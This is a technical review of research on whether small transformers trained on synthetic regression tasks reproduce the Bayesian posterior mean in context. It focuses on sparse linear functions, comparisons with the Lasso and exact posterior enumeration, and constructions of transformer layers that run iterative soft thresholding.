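# Do transformers find the Bayesian posterior in context? Sparse, Fourier and Gaussian-process tasks

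## How a trained transformer is compared with the best possible prediction

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few French words and their English translations will often translate the next French word correctly. These models are transformers, which process a sequence of items through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use information from other positions.

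A language model's in-context predictions are hard to compare with the best possible ones, because nobody can write down the distribution of its training text. Small regression problems avoid this problem. Researchers choose a probability distribution over functions, called the task prior, and train a transformer from scratch on examples from functions drawn at random from it. They then test how well the transformer predicts the output of a new function after a handful of examples. Bayesian inference reweights every function in the prior by how probable it makes the observed examples, which gives the posterior. Because the researchers know the prior, they can in principle use the posterior to work out the best prediction for every prompt and compare the transformer's output with it. It is still unclear whether the transformer computes that prediction or another that needs less computation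 and scores about as well.

### The training setup

Most of this work follows the method of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). For each prompt, a program draws a function f from the prior, generates a list of random inputs, computes the outputs, and arranges the pairs in sequence as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on. At each input, the network predicts the function's value there using only the earlier pairs. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all these positions, so one prompt trains the network at every context length k, where k is the number of examples before the prediction, starting from zero. In the basic version, the function is linear, f(x) = w·x, and the inputs and weights are 20-dimensional and drawn from a standard Gaussian.

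The usual model is a small transformer based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a width of 256 and 9.5 million parameters, and each position can use information only from earlier ones. Training runs for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, and the prompts contain no text. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues start with simpler functions and gradually make them harder. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, kept these settings for most of their experiments but left out the positional encodings, which mark each item's place in the sequence, because the model then performed better on prompts longer than those in training.

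Memorising functions from training cannot explain the network's accuracy. It is trained on 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of these would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The trained model's error falls below 0.001 after 40 examples, so it must be working something out from the prompt.

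### What minimises the training loss

Let D stand for the k examples in the prompt, x for the new input, and μ for the posterior mean: the average of f(x) over all functions, each weighted by its probability given D. For any prediction m that the network might make,

E[(f(x) − m)² | D, x] = (m − μ)² + Var(f(x) | D).

The formula follows from writing f(x) − m as (f(x) − μ) + (μ − m), squaring it, and averaging over the posterior. The cross term averages to zero because μ is the posterior mean of f(x). Only the first term on the right of the formula depends on m, and it is zero when m = μ. The posterior mean is therefore the best prediction for each prompt, and so also on average over prompts. The formula still holds if the examples are noisy. Scoring against a noisy output adds the noise variance, which no prediction can reduce.

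Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the average of the first term the Bayes gap and the average of the second the posterior variance. The Bayes gap measures how far the network falls short of the best possible prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the function that remains after k examples, and only more examples can reduce it. In one experiment, they mixed two families of functions for which the posterior mean has a closed form, so they could measure the gap directly on 1,000 test prompts. The gap generally fell as they trained on more prompts or longer ones.

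The proof concerns the best of all possible predictors, and doesn't guarantee that a real network, with a finite size and a finite training run, will match it. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, varied the depth of models trained on noiseless linear problems. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and only models with eight or more layers matched the optimum. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) recommends using the Bayes predictor as an optimal reference for numerical tests, without assuming that a trained network equals it.

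Squared error asks for a single number. A network can instead output a whole probability distribution q for the next output y, and its loss is then −log q(y), the log loss. What this loss favours is the posterior predictive distribution p, the full distribution of the next output given the examples and the prior. For a fixed prompt the average of −log q(y) under p splits in two:

E[−log q(y)] = KL(p‖q) + H(p).

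Here H(p) is the entropy of p, which does not depend on the network, and KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(y) − log q(y) under p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The expected loss over prompts is therefore the expected divergence plus a constant.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, built a method on this fact. Their prior-data fitted network is a transformer that trains on datasets simulated from a prior and outputs the posterior predictive distribution for a new input. The method only requires being able to sample from the prior. For regression, they divide the output range into bins that are equally likely under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each. This turns regression into classification, which neural networks handle well, and allows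 predictions with shapes such as two peaks or a long tail. With enough bins, the distribution can approximate any reasonably well-behaved density on a bounded range as closely as desired. Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions for which the exact answer is available. Schiekiera (2026), in *LinearPFN*, applies the same idea to choosing variables in linear models.

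### One example under three priors

A case small enough to work out by hand shows why the choice of prior matters. The task has a single weight w and outputs y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 1. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1.

Suppose first that w comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² = 1. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−½(1 − w)² − ½w²), so the posterior is a Gaussian with mean ½ and variance ½. For a new input x = 2, the best prediction is 1, with a posterior variance of 2. Ordinary least squares fits the example exactly with w = 1 and predicts 2, which raises the expected squared error from 2 to 3.

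The same ½ is also the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable value of w, because a Gaussian peaks at its mean. It also minimises (1 − w)² + w², the ridge regression objective with penalty σ²/τ² = 1. These equivalences hold in many dimensions too. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the prior variance in eight dimensions, the ridge penalty that best described their transformer was always the one given by Bayes' rule.

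That result supports the Bayesian account, but with a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean, the MAP estimate and regularised least squares all give the same prediction. A transformer that matches one matches all three, so we can't tell from the experiment which one it computes.

Now change the prior to a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|w|/b) and has a sharp peak at zero. Taking the logarithm of the posterior and multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for the MAP estimate into the problem of minimising

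Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (2σ²/b) Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

This is the Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the same penalty, and *The Bayesian Lasso* (Park and Casella, 2008) traces the Bayesian interpretation to Robert Tibshirani's original Lasso paper of 1996. The penalty has a corner at zero, so the Lasso sets some weights to exactly zero. Here, with b = 1, the Lasso minimises (1 − w)² + 2|w|, and the minimum is at w = 0. The posterior mean is about 0.50, because most of the posterior probability lies on positive weights. At x = 2, the Lasso therefore predicts 0, while the posterior mean predicts about 1.

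So the Lasso is not the best predictor under squared error even when its own prior is the true one. *Bayesian lasso regression* (Hans, 2009) makes the general point that Lasso predictions need not agree with Bayesian ones, though they can be close. On a medical dataset with 442 observations and ten variables, Park and Casella found that the Bayesian posterior medians were remarkably similar to the Lasso estimates, although none of the medians was exactly zero. This similarity makes the transformer experiments harder to interpret, because a network whose predictions are close to one method's may be close to both.

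The third prior, called a spike-and-slab prior, sets w to exactly zero with probability ½ and otherwise draws it from the standard Gaussian. Computing its posterior also requires the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed examples under a whole class of functions, averaged over the prior within that class. If w = 0, the output y is pure noise and its density at 1 is 0.242. If w is Gaussian, y has variance 2 and its density at 1 is 0.220. The Gaussian class includes w = 1, which fits perfectly, but its marginal likelihood is slightly lower because more than half of its prior probability is on weights that fit worse than zero does. The posterior probability that w is nonzero is 0.220 / (0.242 + 0.220), or about 0.48. Given that w is nonzero, its mean is ½, as before. The posterior mean is therefore about 0.24, while the most probable value is zero.

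Panwar and colleagues derive the general rule behind this sum. When the prior mixes several classes of functions, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the classes' posterior means, with each class weighted in proportion to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. This average is easy to compute for two classes, but there are 1,140 classes if any three of 20 weights may be nonzero, and the number grows quickly with the dimension. Because averaging over so many classes takes a lot of computation, researchers often use a proxy estimator, a computable method that stands in for the posterior mean, as Panwar and colleagues did with the Lasso for sparse weights.

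### Error curves and implied weights

The simplest comparison plots squared error against the number of examples in the context, k, for both the transformer and the reference method. Each point is an average over many fresh prompts (1,280 is a common number). For noiseless linear functions with a Gaussian prior in d dimensions, the posterior mean is the fit with the smallest weights that passes through all the examples. It recovers the part of the true weight vector w that lies in the directions the inputs span and sets the rest to zero. Its normalised error, the squared error divided by d, is therefore 1 − k/d. When d = 20, this is a half after 10 examples and zero after 20. The transformer of Garg and colleagues follows this line closely, with an error of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

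A network's error curve can match the reference's even when their predictions differ, so a matching curve is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if the posterior mean for some prompt is 1, predictions of 0.9 and 1.1 both have an expected error 0.01 above the minimum. Averaging over prompts leaves more room for such disagreement. The one exception is when the reference is the exact posterior mean. By the identity above, a network with the same expected error then has a Bayes gap of zero, so the two must agree on essentially every prompt. Matching a proxy's error does not guarantee this agreement. If the network and the proxy each have a normalised error 0.01 above the optimum, the mean squared difference between their predictions can be anything from zero to 0.04. A difference of 0.04 is large late in a prompt, where the errors are themselves a few hundredths.

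Comparing the predictions themselves is better. Akyürek and colleagues measure the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs on the same prompts. For linear functions, they also compare weights. They hold the examples fixed, query the network at a set of new inputs, and find the weight vector that best reproduces its predictions, called the implied weights. As *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) explains, the best prediction for a linear function is the posterior-mean weight vector times the input. A network that predicts optimally must therefore have the posterior-mean weights as its implied weights. Researchers can check these weights coordinate by coordinate, for instance to see whether they shrink smoothly or drop to zero.

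The method assumes that the network's prediction is close to linear in the query, which the architecture does not guarantee. Garg and colleagues checked this by moving the query along random directions while holding the examples fixed. The output stayed close to the correct straight line as long as the query was about as large as the training inputs.

Panwar and colleagues made both comparisons on a prior where they could compute the exact posterior mean and it differs from ridge regression. Each weight vector had ten coordinates, the first either 3 or −3 with equal probability and the other nine standard Gaussian. The transformer's error curve almost exactly matched that of the posterior mean, and its implied weights were almost identical to the posterior-mean weights at every context length. This is much stronger evidence than the plain Gaussian case can give, though the prior is still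 simple, with only two classes to average over.

When the functions are not linear in the input, there may be no short list of weights to recover. If the input is one-dimensional, one can instead hold the examples fixed, vary the query across its whole range, and plot the network's curve on top of the reference curve.

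## Three-sparse linear functions: the match with Lasso and the exact posterior

The exact posterior mean is easy to compute when there are only two classes of functions to average over, and the transformer reproduces it. Sparse weight vectors, in which most weights are exactly zero, raise the number of classes to more than a thousand. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer's error closely followed that of the Lasso on one such task. But when examples are few, both the Lasso and the transformer are far from the best possible predictor on this task, so the result is not another match with the posterior.

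### The 2022 experiment

For each function, Garg and colleagues drew 20 standard Gaussian weights, kept three at random and set the other 17 to zero. The positions of the nonzero weights are called the support, and there are C(20,3) = 1,140 possible supports. The outputs had no noise. Training began with functions of only the first five coordinates and added a coordinate every 2,000 steps, so it included all 20 from step 30,000. Each support appeared about 26,000 times in the remaining 470,000 steps.

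The table gives the errors, scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1. The last column comes from a calculation explained below.

| Examples | Least squares | Lasso | Transformer | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |

The least-squares error is still 1 − k/20, as with dense weights, because least squares does not use the zeros. The transformer's error is lower, so it has learned something about sparsity. The Lasso has no closed formula, so a solver has to adjust its estimate repeatedly, but the transformer does the same job in a single pass.

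The transformer's small lead over the Lasso at five examples means little, however, because a Lasso tuned for five examples might have done better. Garg and colleagues tried five penalties, each a tenth of the one before, chose the one with the lowest error at ten examples, and used it at every context length.

Two methods with similar errors can also make very different predictions. At five examples, the two errors alone are consistent with a mean squared difference of anywhere from 0.0007 to 2.4 between the transformer's predictions and the Lasso's. At ten examples, the upper limit is still 0.34, about four times either method's error.

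### The implied weights

Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared implied weights as well as errors. The error curves were again close. With few examples, the transformer's implied weights were near the least-squares weights, and with more examples they came to agree with the Lasso weights. For one test function they plotted, the three nonzero positions stood out once the prompt held more than about ten examples. The transformer and the Lasso therefore seem to have similar errors late in the prompt because they arrive at similar weights.

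Panwar and colleagues suggested a Bayesian explanation for the network's behavior on short prompts. The prior is symmetric around zero, and a few examples should leave the posterior close to the prior, so the posterior mean should be close to zero. The least-squares weights are also small when there are few examples, which would explain why the network seems to follow least squares first and the Lasso later.

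They compared the transformer with the Lasso rather than the posterior mean, because computing the posterior mean "appears to be intractable". They expected the Lasso to approach the posterior mean as the number of examples grows, but left it to future work to check whether the two are close at the context lengths they tested.

Matching the Lasso may not mean matching the exact posterior, because the Laplace prior behind the Lasso is not the prior that generated the data. Under the Laplace prior, no weight is ever exactly zero, and the number of important weights isn't fixed at three. The true prior specifies that exactly three weights are nonzero, and knowing this helps a great deal when there are few examples.

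### Summing over 1,140 supports

The posterior mean for this task has an explicit formula. Let X be the matrix whose k rows are the inputs in the prompt, and let y be the list of outputs. For a support S, let X_S be the three columns of X at the positions in S. To cover noisy data as well, suppose each output has Gaussian noise of variance σ².

If S were known, only three Gaussian weights would remain to be estimated, and their posterior mean would be the ridge solution

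m_S = (X_Sᵀ X_S + σ² I)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ y.

The support is not known, so each one needs a probability. Given S, the outputs are sums of Gaussian variables and are therefore jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance X_S X_Sᵀ + σ² I. The marginal likelihood of S is the density of that Gaussian at the observed outputs:

p(y | S) = N(y; 0, X_S X_Sᵀ + σ² I).

All supports have the same prior probability, 1/1,140, which cancels. With m_S extended by zeros to all 20 positions, the posterior mean is

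Σ_S p(y | S) m_S / Σ_S p(y | S).

This is the rule for mixtures of function classes, applied to 1,140 classes. Researchers in signal processing have long used the same formula. *On MMSE and MAP Denoising Under Sparse Representation Modeling* (2010) derives it and calls each m_S an "oracle" solution, meaning the one you would compute if you knew the support. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) works out a case with only two supports, one containing half of the coordinates and the other containing all of them. The best predictor in that case is also a weighted mixture of least-squares solutions.

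Evaluating 1,280 prompts at 40 context lengths means solving about 58 million systems of three equations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. "Intractable" is therefore the wrong word for three nonzero weights out of 20, though it is fair for the general problem, since the number of supports grows very quickly with the dimension and the number of nonzero weights.

The experiment has no noise, so with one, two or three examples, every support can fit the outputs exactly. With three examples, each support has exactly one solution, w_S = X_S⁻¹ y, which gives 1,140 candidate weight vectors. A candidate's probability is proportional to exp(−½‖w_S‖²) / |det X_S|, which favours small weights. The posterior mean averages over all the candidates and generally has no zeros.

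With the fourth example, a wrong support has three adjustable weights but four equations to satisfy, and the probability that it satisfies all four exactly is zero. The true support still fits, so its posterior probability jumps to one. From then on, the posterior mean equals the true weight vector and the best possible error is zero.

In *Distributed Compressive Sensing*, Baron, Duarte and colleagues (2009) proved the general result that K + 1 noiseless Gaussian measurements identify a vector with K nonzero entries with probability one, while K or fewer do not, apart from pathological cases. Their proof recovers the vector by searching for the one with the fewest nonzero entries that fits the data. The probability-one guarantee applies to a vector chosen independently of the measurements, as it is here. Recovering every vector with K nonzero entries from the same set of inputs takes 2K measurements,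 or six in this case.

At five examples, the exact posterior mean has an error of 0, the transformer 0.58 and the Lasso 0.62. The posterior variance is also zero, so the data already determine the function and the transformer's whole error is a Bayes gap. The transformer resembles the Lasso here because both fail to recover that function. The transformer covers 23% of the distance from least squares to the posterior mean at five examples and 82% at ten.

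The calculation also limits the Bayesian explanation for the small implied weights, because uncertainty about the support justifies them only for up to three examples. From the fourth example on, the posterior mean is the true weight vector, so implied weights that stay close to zero differ from it. If the support becomes visible only after about ten examples, the network finds it about six examples late. Panwar and colleagues compared the implied weights with the true ones, which from the fourth example on is the same as comparing them with the posterior mean.

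A smaller case shows how the Lasso can miss an answer that the data determine. Suppose exactly one of three weights is nonzero, and the first example has input (3, 1, 0) and output 1.5. The only candidates that fit are (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0). Their marginal likelihoods are 0.117 and 0.130, so their posterior probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52, and the posterior mean is about (0.24, 0.79, 0).

The second example has input (0, 1, 3) and output 1.5. The first candidate predicts 0 for this input, so the posterior now puts all its probability on (0, 1.5, 0). But the vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) also fits both examples, and its absolute weights add up to 1, compared with 1.5 for the true vector. A Lasso with a very small penalty therefore chooses (0.5, 0, 0.5). The prior rules this vector out because it has two nonzero weights, but the Lasso penalty doesn't take into account how many weights should be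 nonzero. For the input (1, 1, 1), the posterior mean predicts 1.5 and the Lasso predicts 1.

With enough examples, the Lasso recovers the true vector. Panwar and colleagues quote a bound of 2s log(d/s) + 5s/4 examples for exact recovery by this kind of method, with s nonzero weights in d dimensions. For the task here, that is about 15 examples, while the posterior mean needs four. The comparison between the transformer and the Lasso is least informative between four and about 15 examples, where the two share most of their error.

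### How noise narrows the gap

The jump at the fourth example depends on the data being noiseless. With noise, no support fits exactly, but every support keeps some probability. A wrong support's misfit r is the distance from the observed outputs to the nearest outputs that a function with that support can produce. When the noise standard deviation σ is small, the support's probability relative to the true one falls roughly as exp(−r²/2σ²). A support whose misfit is no larger than the noise therefore remains plausible.

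Many wrong supports fit four examples to within the noise. With four examples, the misfit of a wrong support is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the sum of the squares of the true weights it leaves out. Of the 1,139 wrong supports, 51 share two positions with the true one, 408 share one and 680 share none. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 1.7. Averaged over the weights, the expected number of wrong supports with a misfit within the typical size of the noise is about 90 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about ten when it has a standard deviation of 0.01.

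A fifth example cuts these numbers to about 23 and one. Many of the remaining supports leave out a true weight that is close to zero, so they do little harm to the prediction. Noise this small therefore delays the exact solution by a few examples but does not remove the posterior's advantage. Baron and colleagues warn of the same weakness in recovery from K + 1 measurements, which can be very poorly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Methods like the Lasso avoid both this problem and the search over supports, but they need more measurements.

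Heavier noise has a larger effect. The noiseless output has variance 3, so an example with noise variance σ² carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 3/σ²) bits of information on average. For σ² = 1 that is one bit per example. Identifying one of the 1,140 possible supports takes 10.2 bits, so even an ideal reasoner needs at least 11 examples to be sure which is correct. With five examples, Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate when information is limited, implies that the best possible guess is wrong at least 40% of the time.

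The average normalised prediction error after k examples also has a lower bound, σ²/(σ² + k), even when the support is known. At σ² = 1, this bound is 0.17 after five examples and 0.09 after ten. At σ² = 10, it is 0.67 after five examples, so no method can improve on predicting zero by more than a third. A network that matched the Lasso on data like these could not be very far from the posterior mean.

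Theoretical results also favor the Lasso in the noisy case. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) reports that, in some regimes, the number of measurements the Lasso needs grows at the same rate as the information-theoretic minimum. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer of moderate depth can approximate the Lasso in context, and that the resulting error in a standard sparse model is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Both results concern growth rates, and a method with an optimal rate can still need several times as many examples as the posterior mean, which is a big difference when the prompt has only five.

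With noise, the most probable support and the average over supports also give different weights, whereas without noise they agree from the fourth example onward. Elad and Yavneh's *A Weighted Average of Sparse Representations is Better than the Sparsest One* showed that averaging is far more accurate than choosing the single most probable representation, especially when the noise is moderate or strong. *MMSE Approximation For Sparse Coding Algorithms Using Stochastic Resonance* (2018) points out that the average is a dense vector even though every vector in the prior is sparse. A network that follows the posterior on noisy data should therefore have small nonzero implied weights where the Lasso has exact zeros.

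Some evidence suggests that a trained network can do better than the Lasso. *TabPFN* (2025) tests a prior-data fitted network of the same name, built for tabular data, on sparse linear regression. The network tended to beat the Lasso when ten or fewer weights were nonzero, and its lead grew with the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio. The effect of noise is what we would expect from the calculation above, but the lead probably grew with more data because the Lasso penalty also shrinks the weights that ought to be large. *TabPFN* reports that the network's estimates had less of this bias. The paper compares the network only with the Lasso and two related methods, so the results don't show how close it came to the posterior.

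### What the network can compute

Everything so far concerns what the examples determine. It is a separate question whether a network with 12 layers could work it out.

In general, the exact answer is hard to compute. *MMSE Approximation For Sparse Coding Algorithms Using Stochastic Resonance* describes both averaging over supports and choosing the most probable one as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently. It adds that a few supports usually dominate the sum, so good approximations are possible. But exact enumeration soon becomes impossible. For example, a sparse-recovery experiment in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses 100-dimensional vectors with 0 to 95 nonzero entries, and there are about 10²⁹ supports of size 50 alone. The study uses the Lasso as its baseline.

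For three nonzero weights out of 20, the network can do enough arithmetic to score every possible support. Once the inner products between the columns of X and the outputs are available, scoring one support takes perhaps a hundred operations, or roughly 100,000 for all 1,140. A network with 9.5 million parameters does several million multiplications at every position. However, attention and feedforward layers have no built-in operation for solving equations or comparing a thousand candidates, so training would have to find weights that approximate the whole calculation within 12 steps.

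An iterative method such as the Lasso suits the architecture better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that transformers can solve Lasso problems with a learned optimisation method whose accuracy improves at a guaranteed rate with the number of layers. This makes Lasso-like behaviour plausible for a network of fixed depth, but it does not show that Garg and colleagues' network works this way.

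Limited precision might also contribute to the error. Even on dense linear functions with 40 examples, the network's error of 0.0006 means it is typically off by about 2.4% of the size of the output. If its internal calculations on the sparse task were similarly inaccurate, the effect would be like noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04. About 40 wrong supports would then still fit four examples, and about seven would still fit five. Imprecision could therefore explain some of the error on the shortest prompts. It cannot explain the 0.09 at ten examples, because an ideal reasoner would have almost no error by then with noise that small. More likely, the network's method doesn't use all the information in the examples.

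Experiments on another prior show a similar shortfall. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* uses a prior with a limited number of weight vectors, arranged as the leaves of a binary tree. The efficient way to find the right vector is to search step by step, using the sign of one weight to determine which weight to examine next. A network with several layers learned to search this way and beat the best single-layer strategy the researchers could find. When they replaced part of its internal state with the state from a prompt on a distant branch, its error rose sharply. But the network did worse than a simple hand-written version of the same search. The researchers ruled out two explanations for this gap, too few examples and feedforward layers that were too small.

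Those networks use a simplified form of attention and can pass only a few numbers between examples, so the result applies only loosely to the sparse task. It does show that training can produce the right kind of procedure without reaching the best version of it, even when a better version is theoretically possible.

Panwar and colleagues suggest that when a transformer seems to run a simpler algorithm, that algorithm may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference within the network's capacity. If this is right, larger networks should do better on short sparse prompts, and the error at five examples should fall from 0.58 towards zero. Garg and colleagues found that larger networks were more accurate, but they varied network size only on dense linear functions. If the error stayed near 0.6 as the networks grew, that would suggest that the obstacle is training's failure to find a better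 algorithm.

A second test would be to add noise to the training prompts. The enumerated posterior mean and the Lasso would then give different weights at every context length, and neither would equal the true weights. Schiekiera has made this kind of comparison for a spike-and-slab prior, checking a trained network against the enumerated posterior when there are few enough variables to enumerate it.

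## How transformer layers can carry out sparse regression

A trained network's errors and implied weights don't show how it arrives at its predictions. Several groups have instead constructed transformer weights that would carry out a known sparse-regression method. Such a construction proves that the architecture can run the method. Experiments on trained networks are still needed to show that training finds those weights, and a comparison with the exact posterior is needed to show that the method gives the posterior mean. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes the two views behind this work, that a pretrained transformer approximates the Bayes rule and that it runs an algorithm on the prompt. Both can be true of the same network only if the algorithm's output is close to the posterior mean.

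### Iterative soft thresholding

The classic way to solve the Lasso is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). With X and y as in the previous section, it minimises

½‖y − Xw‖² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

by starting from w = 0 and repeating two steps. The gradient step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

u = w + (1/L) Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. The shrinkage step then moves each weight towards zero by t = α/L, and sets it to exactly zero if it was already within t of zero. This operation, called soft thresholding and written S_t(u), solves the Lasso problem for a single weight: it gives the v that minimises ½(v − u)² + t|v|.

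A transformer's feedforward layers can do the shrinkage exactly. Many of them use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and

S_t(u) = ReLU(u − t) − ReLU(−u − t).

With t = 0.1, an input of 0.41 gives 0.31 − 0 = 0.31, −0.41 gives 0 − 0.31 = −0.31, and 0.05 gives 0. A feedforward layer normally adds its output to the value already there, so it must output S_t(u) − u. This difference equals ReLU(u − t) − ReLU(u + t) + t, which also takes two units, plus a constant.

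Attention can do the gradient step because the gradient is a sum over examples. Each example contributes its input vector xᵢ multiplied by its residual, yᵢ − w·xᵢ. An attention head similarly uses inner products between positions to weight a sum of vectors. Standard attention weights are always positive, but residuals can be negative, so the constructions replace the standard weighting with a ReLU. They use two heads, one for positive residuals and one for negative ones, which lets one transformer layer carry out one iteration.

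In the three-weight example from the previous section, the inputs were (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), both outputs were 1.5, and the prior allowed only one nonzero weight, so the posterior mean was (0, 1.5, 0). Here L = 11, so setting α = 1.1 gives a threshold of 0.1.

| Iteration | After the gradient step | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.409, 0.273, 0.409) | (0.309, 0.173, 0.309) |
| 2 | (0.418, 0.245, 0.418) | (0.318, 0.145, 0.318) |
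| 8 | (0.473, 0.082, 0.473) | (0.373, 0, 0.373) |

The weights converge to (0.378, 0, 0.378), the Lasso solution for this penalty, so ISTA sets the only weight whose true value is nonzero to zero. The squared distance from the posterior mean is 1.95 after one iteration and 2.54 in the limit. Setting every weight to zero would give a smaller distance than that limit, 2.25. A transformer that ran ISTA perfectly would get further from the posterior mean on this prompt as layers were added.

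### How many layers the Lasso needs

*Transformers as Statisticians* turns this construction into a theorem. For a prompt of N examples, the objective is the Lasso's with the squared error divided by 2N. The theorem assumes that the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/N is at most β and that the Lasso solution has length at most B/2. A transformer with

⌈βB²/ε⌉ + 1

layers can then bring the objective within ε of its minimum. It needs at most two heads per layer and feedforward layers with at most 2d hidden units, where d is the number of weights. Halving the error takes about twice as many layers. For ridge regression on well-conditioned inputs, the same paper needs a number of layers that grows only with log(1/ε).

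These numbers are far too large to explain the 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues. Their weight vectors have a typical length of √3, so B² is about 12, and with ten examples in 20 dimensions β is about 5.8. Twelve layers then guarantee an objective within about 6.4 of the minimum, but setting every weight to zero already gives an objective of about 1.5. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on this network's accuracy. Twelve layers may still be enough, because the bound covers the worst case and ISTA often converges faster.

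A second theorem in the paper concerns prediction error. It assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian noise of variance σ², at most s nonzero weights, and a number of examples of at least order s log(d/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable transformer then has an expected squared error of at most

σ²[1 + O(s log(d/δ)/N)].

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of layers is of order (B²/σ²)(1 + d/N), where B now bounds the length of the true weight vector. This number goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to the noiseless task.

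The guarantee also holds for each sparse weight vector separately, whatever the prior. It is therefore more general than a statement about the posterior mean, but less demanding, because a method that satisfies it can have a much higher average error under a particular prior than the posterior mean.

*Transformers as Statisticians* also shows that a polynomial number of training prompts is enough to learn these methods. The result covers generalisation from a finite training set, but it does not show whether gradient descent would find the constructed weights.

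### Learning the thresholds

ISTA works better when some of its settings are learned. LISTA does this by treating each iteration as a network layer and training the matrices and thresholds on example problems. But LISTA and its classical variants are trained for one fixed X, while in-context learning gives the transformer a new X in every prompt.

Liu and colleagues constructed a transformer that avoids this restriction, and called its algorithm LISTA-VM, for "varying measurements". With n examples in the prompt, layer k computes

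w ← S_θₖ(w − Mₖ Xᵀ(Xw − y)/(2n + 1)).

Training sets the threshold θₖ and the d × d matrix Mₖ for each layer, and both stay the same for every prompt, while X and y come from the prompt. In the proof, Mₖ approximates the inverse of the curvature of the squared error. The network can learn this inverse in advance because it depends on the covariance of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, that covariance is the identity, so the network should have little to learn besides a step size and a threshold for each layer.

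ISTA with a fixed threshold converges to a Lasso solution whose weights are too small, like the 0.378 above. If the thresholds shrink from layer to layer, the early layers can discard weights and the later ones can remove this bias. Liu and colleagues prove that, for noiseless data with bounded inputs and weights, LISTA-VM's distance from the true weight vector after K layers is at most a constant times e^(−aK), where a depends on the number of examples. ISTA's general bound shrinks only like 1/K.

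Without noise, the posterior mean soon equals the true weight vector as examples are added, so LISTA-VM converges to both if the prompt is long enough. However, the proof requires a long prompt. For three nonzero weights out of 20 and a 10% chance of failure, it requires about 5,100/c examples, where c is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. The theorem would cover a prompt of ten examples only if c were above 500.

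The experiments do cover ten examples. Liu and colleagues used the same noiseless task as Garg and colleagues and gave every method 12 layers or iterations. They trained a GPT-2-style network and a smaller transformer with four heads per layer and a width of 42. When X changed from prompt to prompt, the GPT-2-style network had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer, LISTA-VM, and then ISTA and its accelerated version, FISTA. The classical learned solvers did worst because they had trained on a single X. When tested on that same X, they were about as accurate as the small transformer. LISTA trained on many different matrices was still less accurate than LISTA-VM.

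So both trained transformers had lower error than the algorithm meant to explain them. They may run a better version of that algorithm or a different one, and the experiment doesn't show which, because it compares only errors.

Liu and colleagues also changed the task prior by placing all three nonzero weights among the first ten positions, in both training and testing, which cut the number of possible supports from 1,140 to 120. Both transformers became much more accurate, while the other methods hardly improved. The researchers then built a version of LISTA-VM that ignores the last ten positions. Its error was about 0.07, almost ten times lower than that of ordinary LISTA-VM and similar to the small transformer's.

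This is good evidence that training adapts a transformer to the prior. It also shows that training can fail to find a method the network could run. A LISTA-VM whose matrices Mₖ have zeros in the rows and columns of the last ten positions gives the same result as the hand-built version, so this solution was available if the trained matrices were unrestricted, as in the theorem. Even an error of 0.07 is well above the posterior mean's error of zero.

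### What the attention heads do

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on sparse regression tasks with 16 weights, four of them nonzero, and noisy outputs. They then switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the error rose. Every head in the first layer mattered and none stood out, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the others.

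They then removed all but the most important head from every layer after the first and trained the network a little more. At each layer, the pruned network's predictions were almost as good as the original's. A network with only one head in every layer did worse, so the extra heads seem useful mainly in the first layer. The additional training weakens this evidence somewhat, since the pruned network could have learned a new way to do the task.

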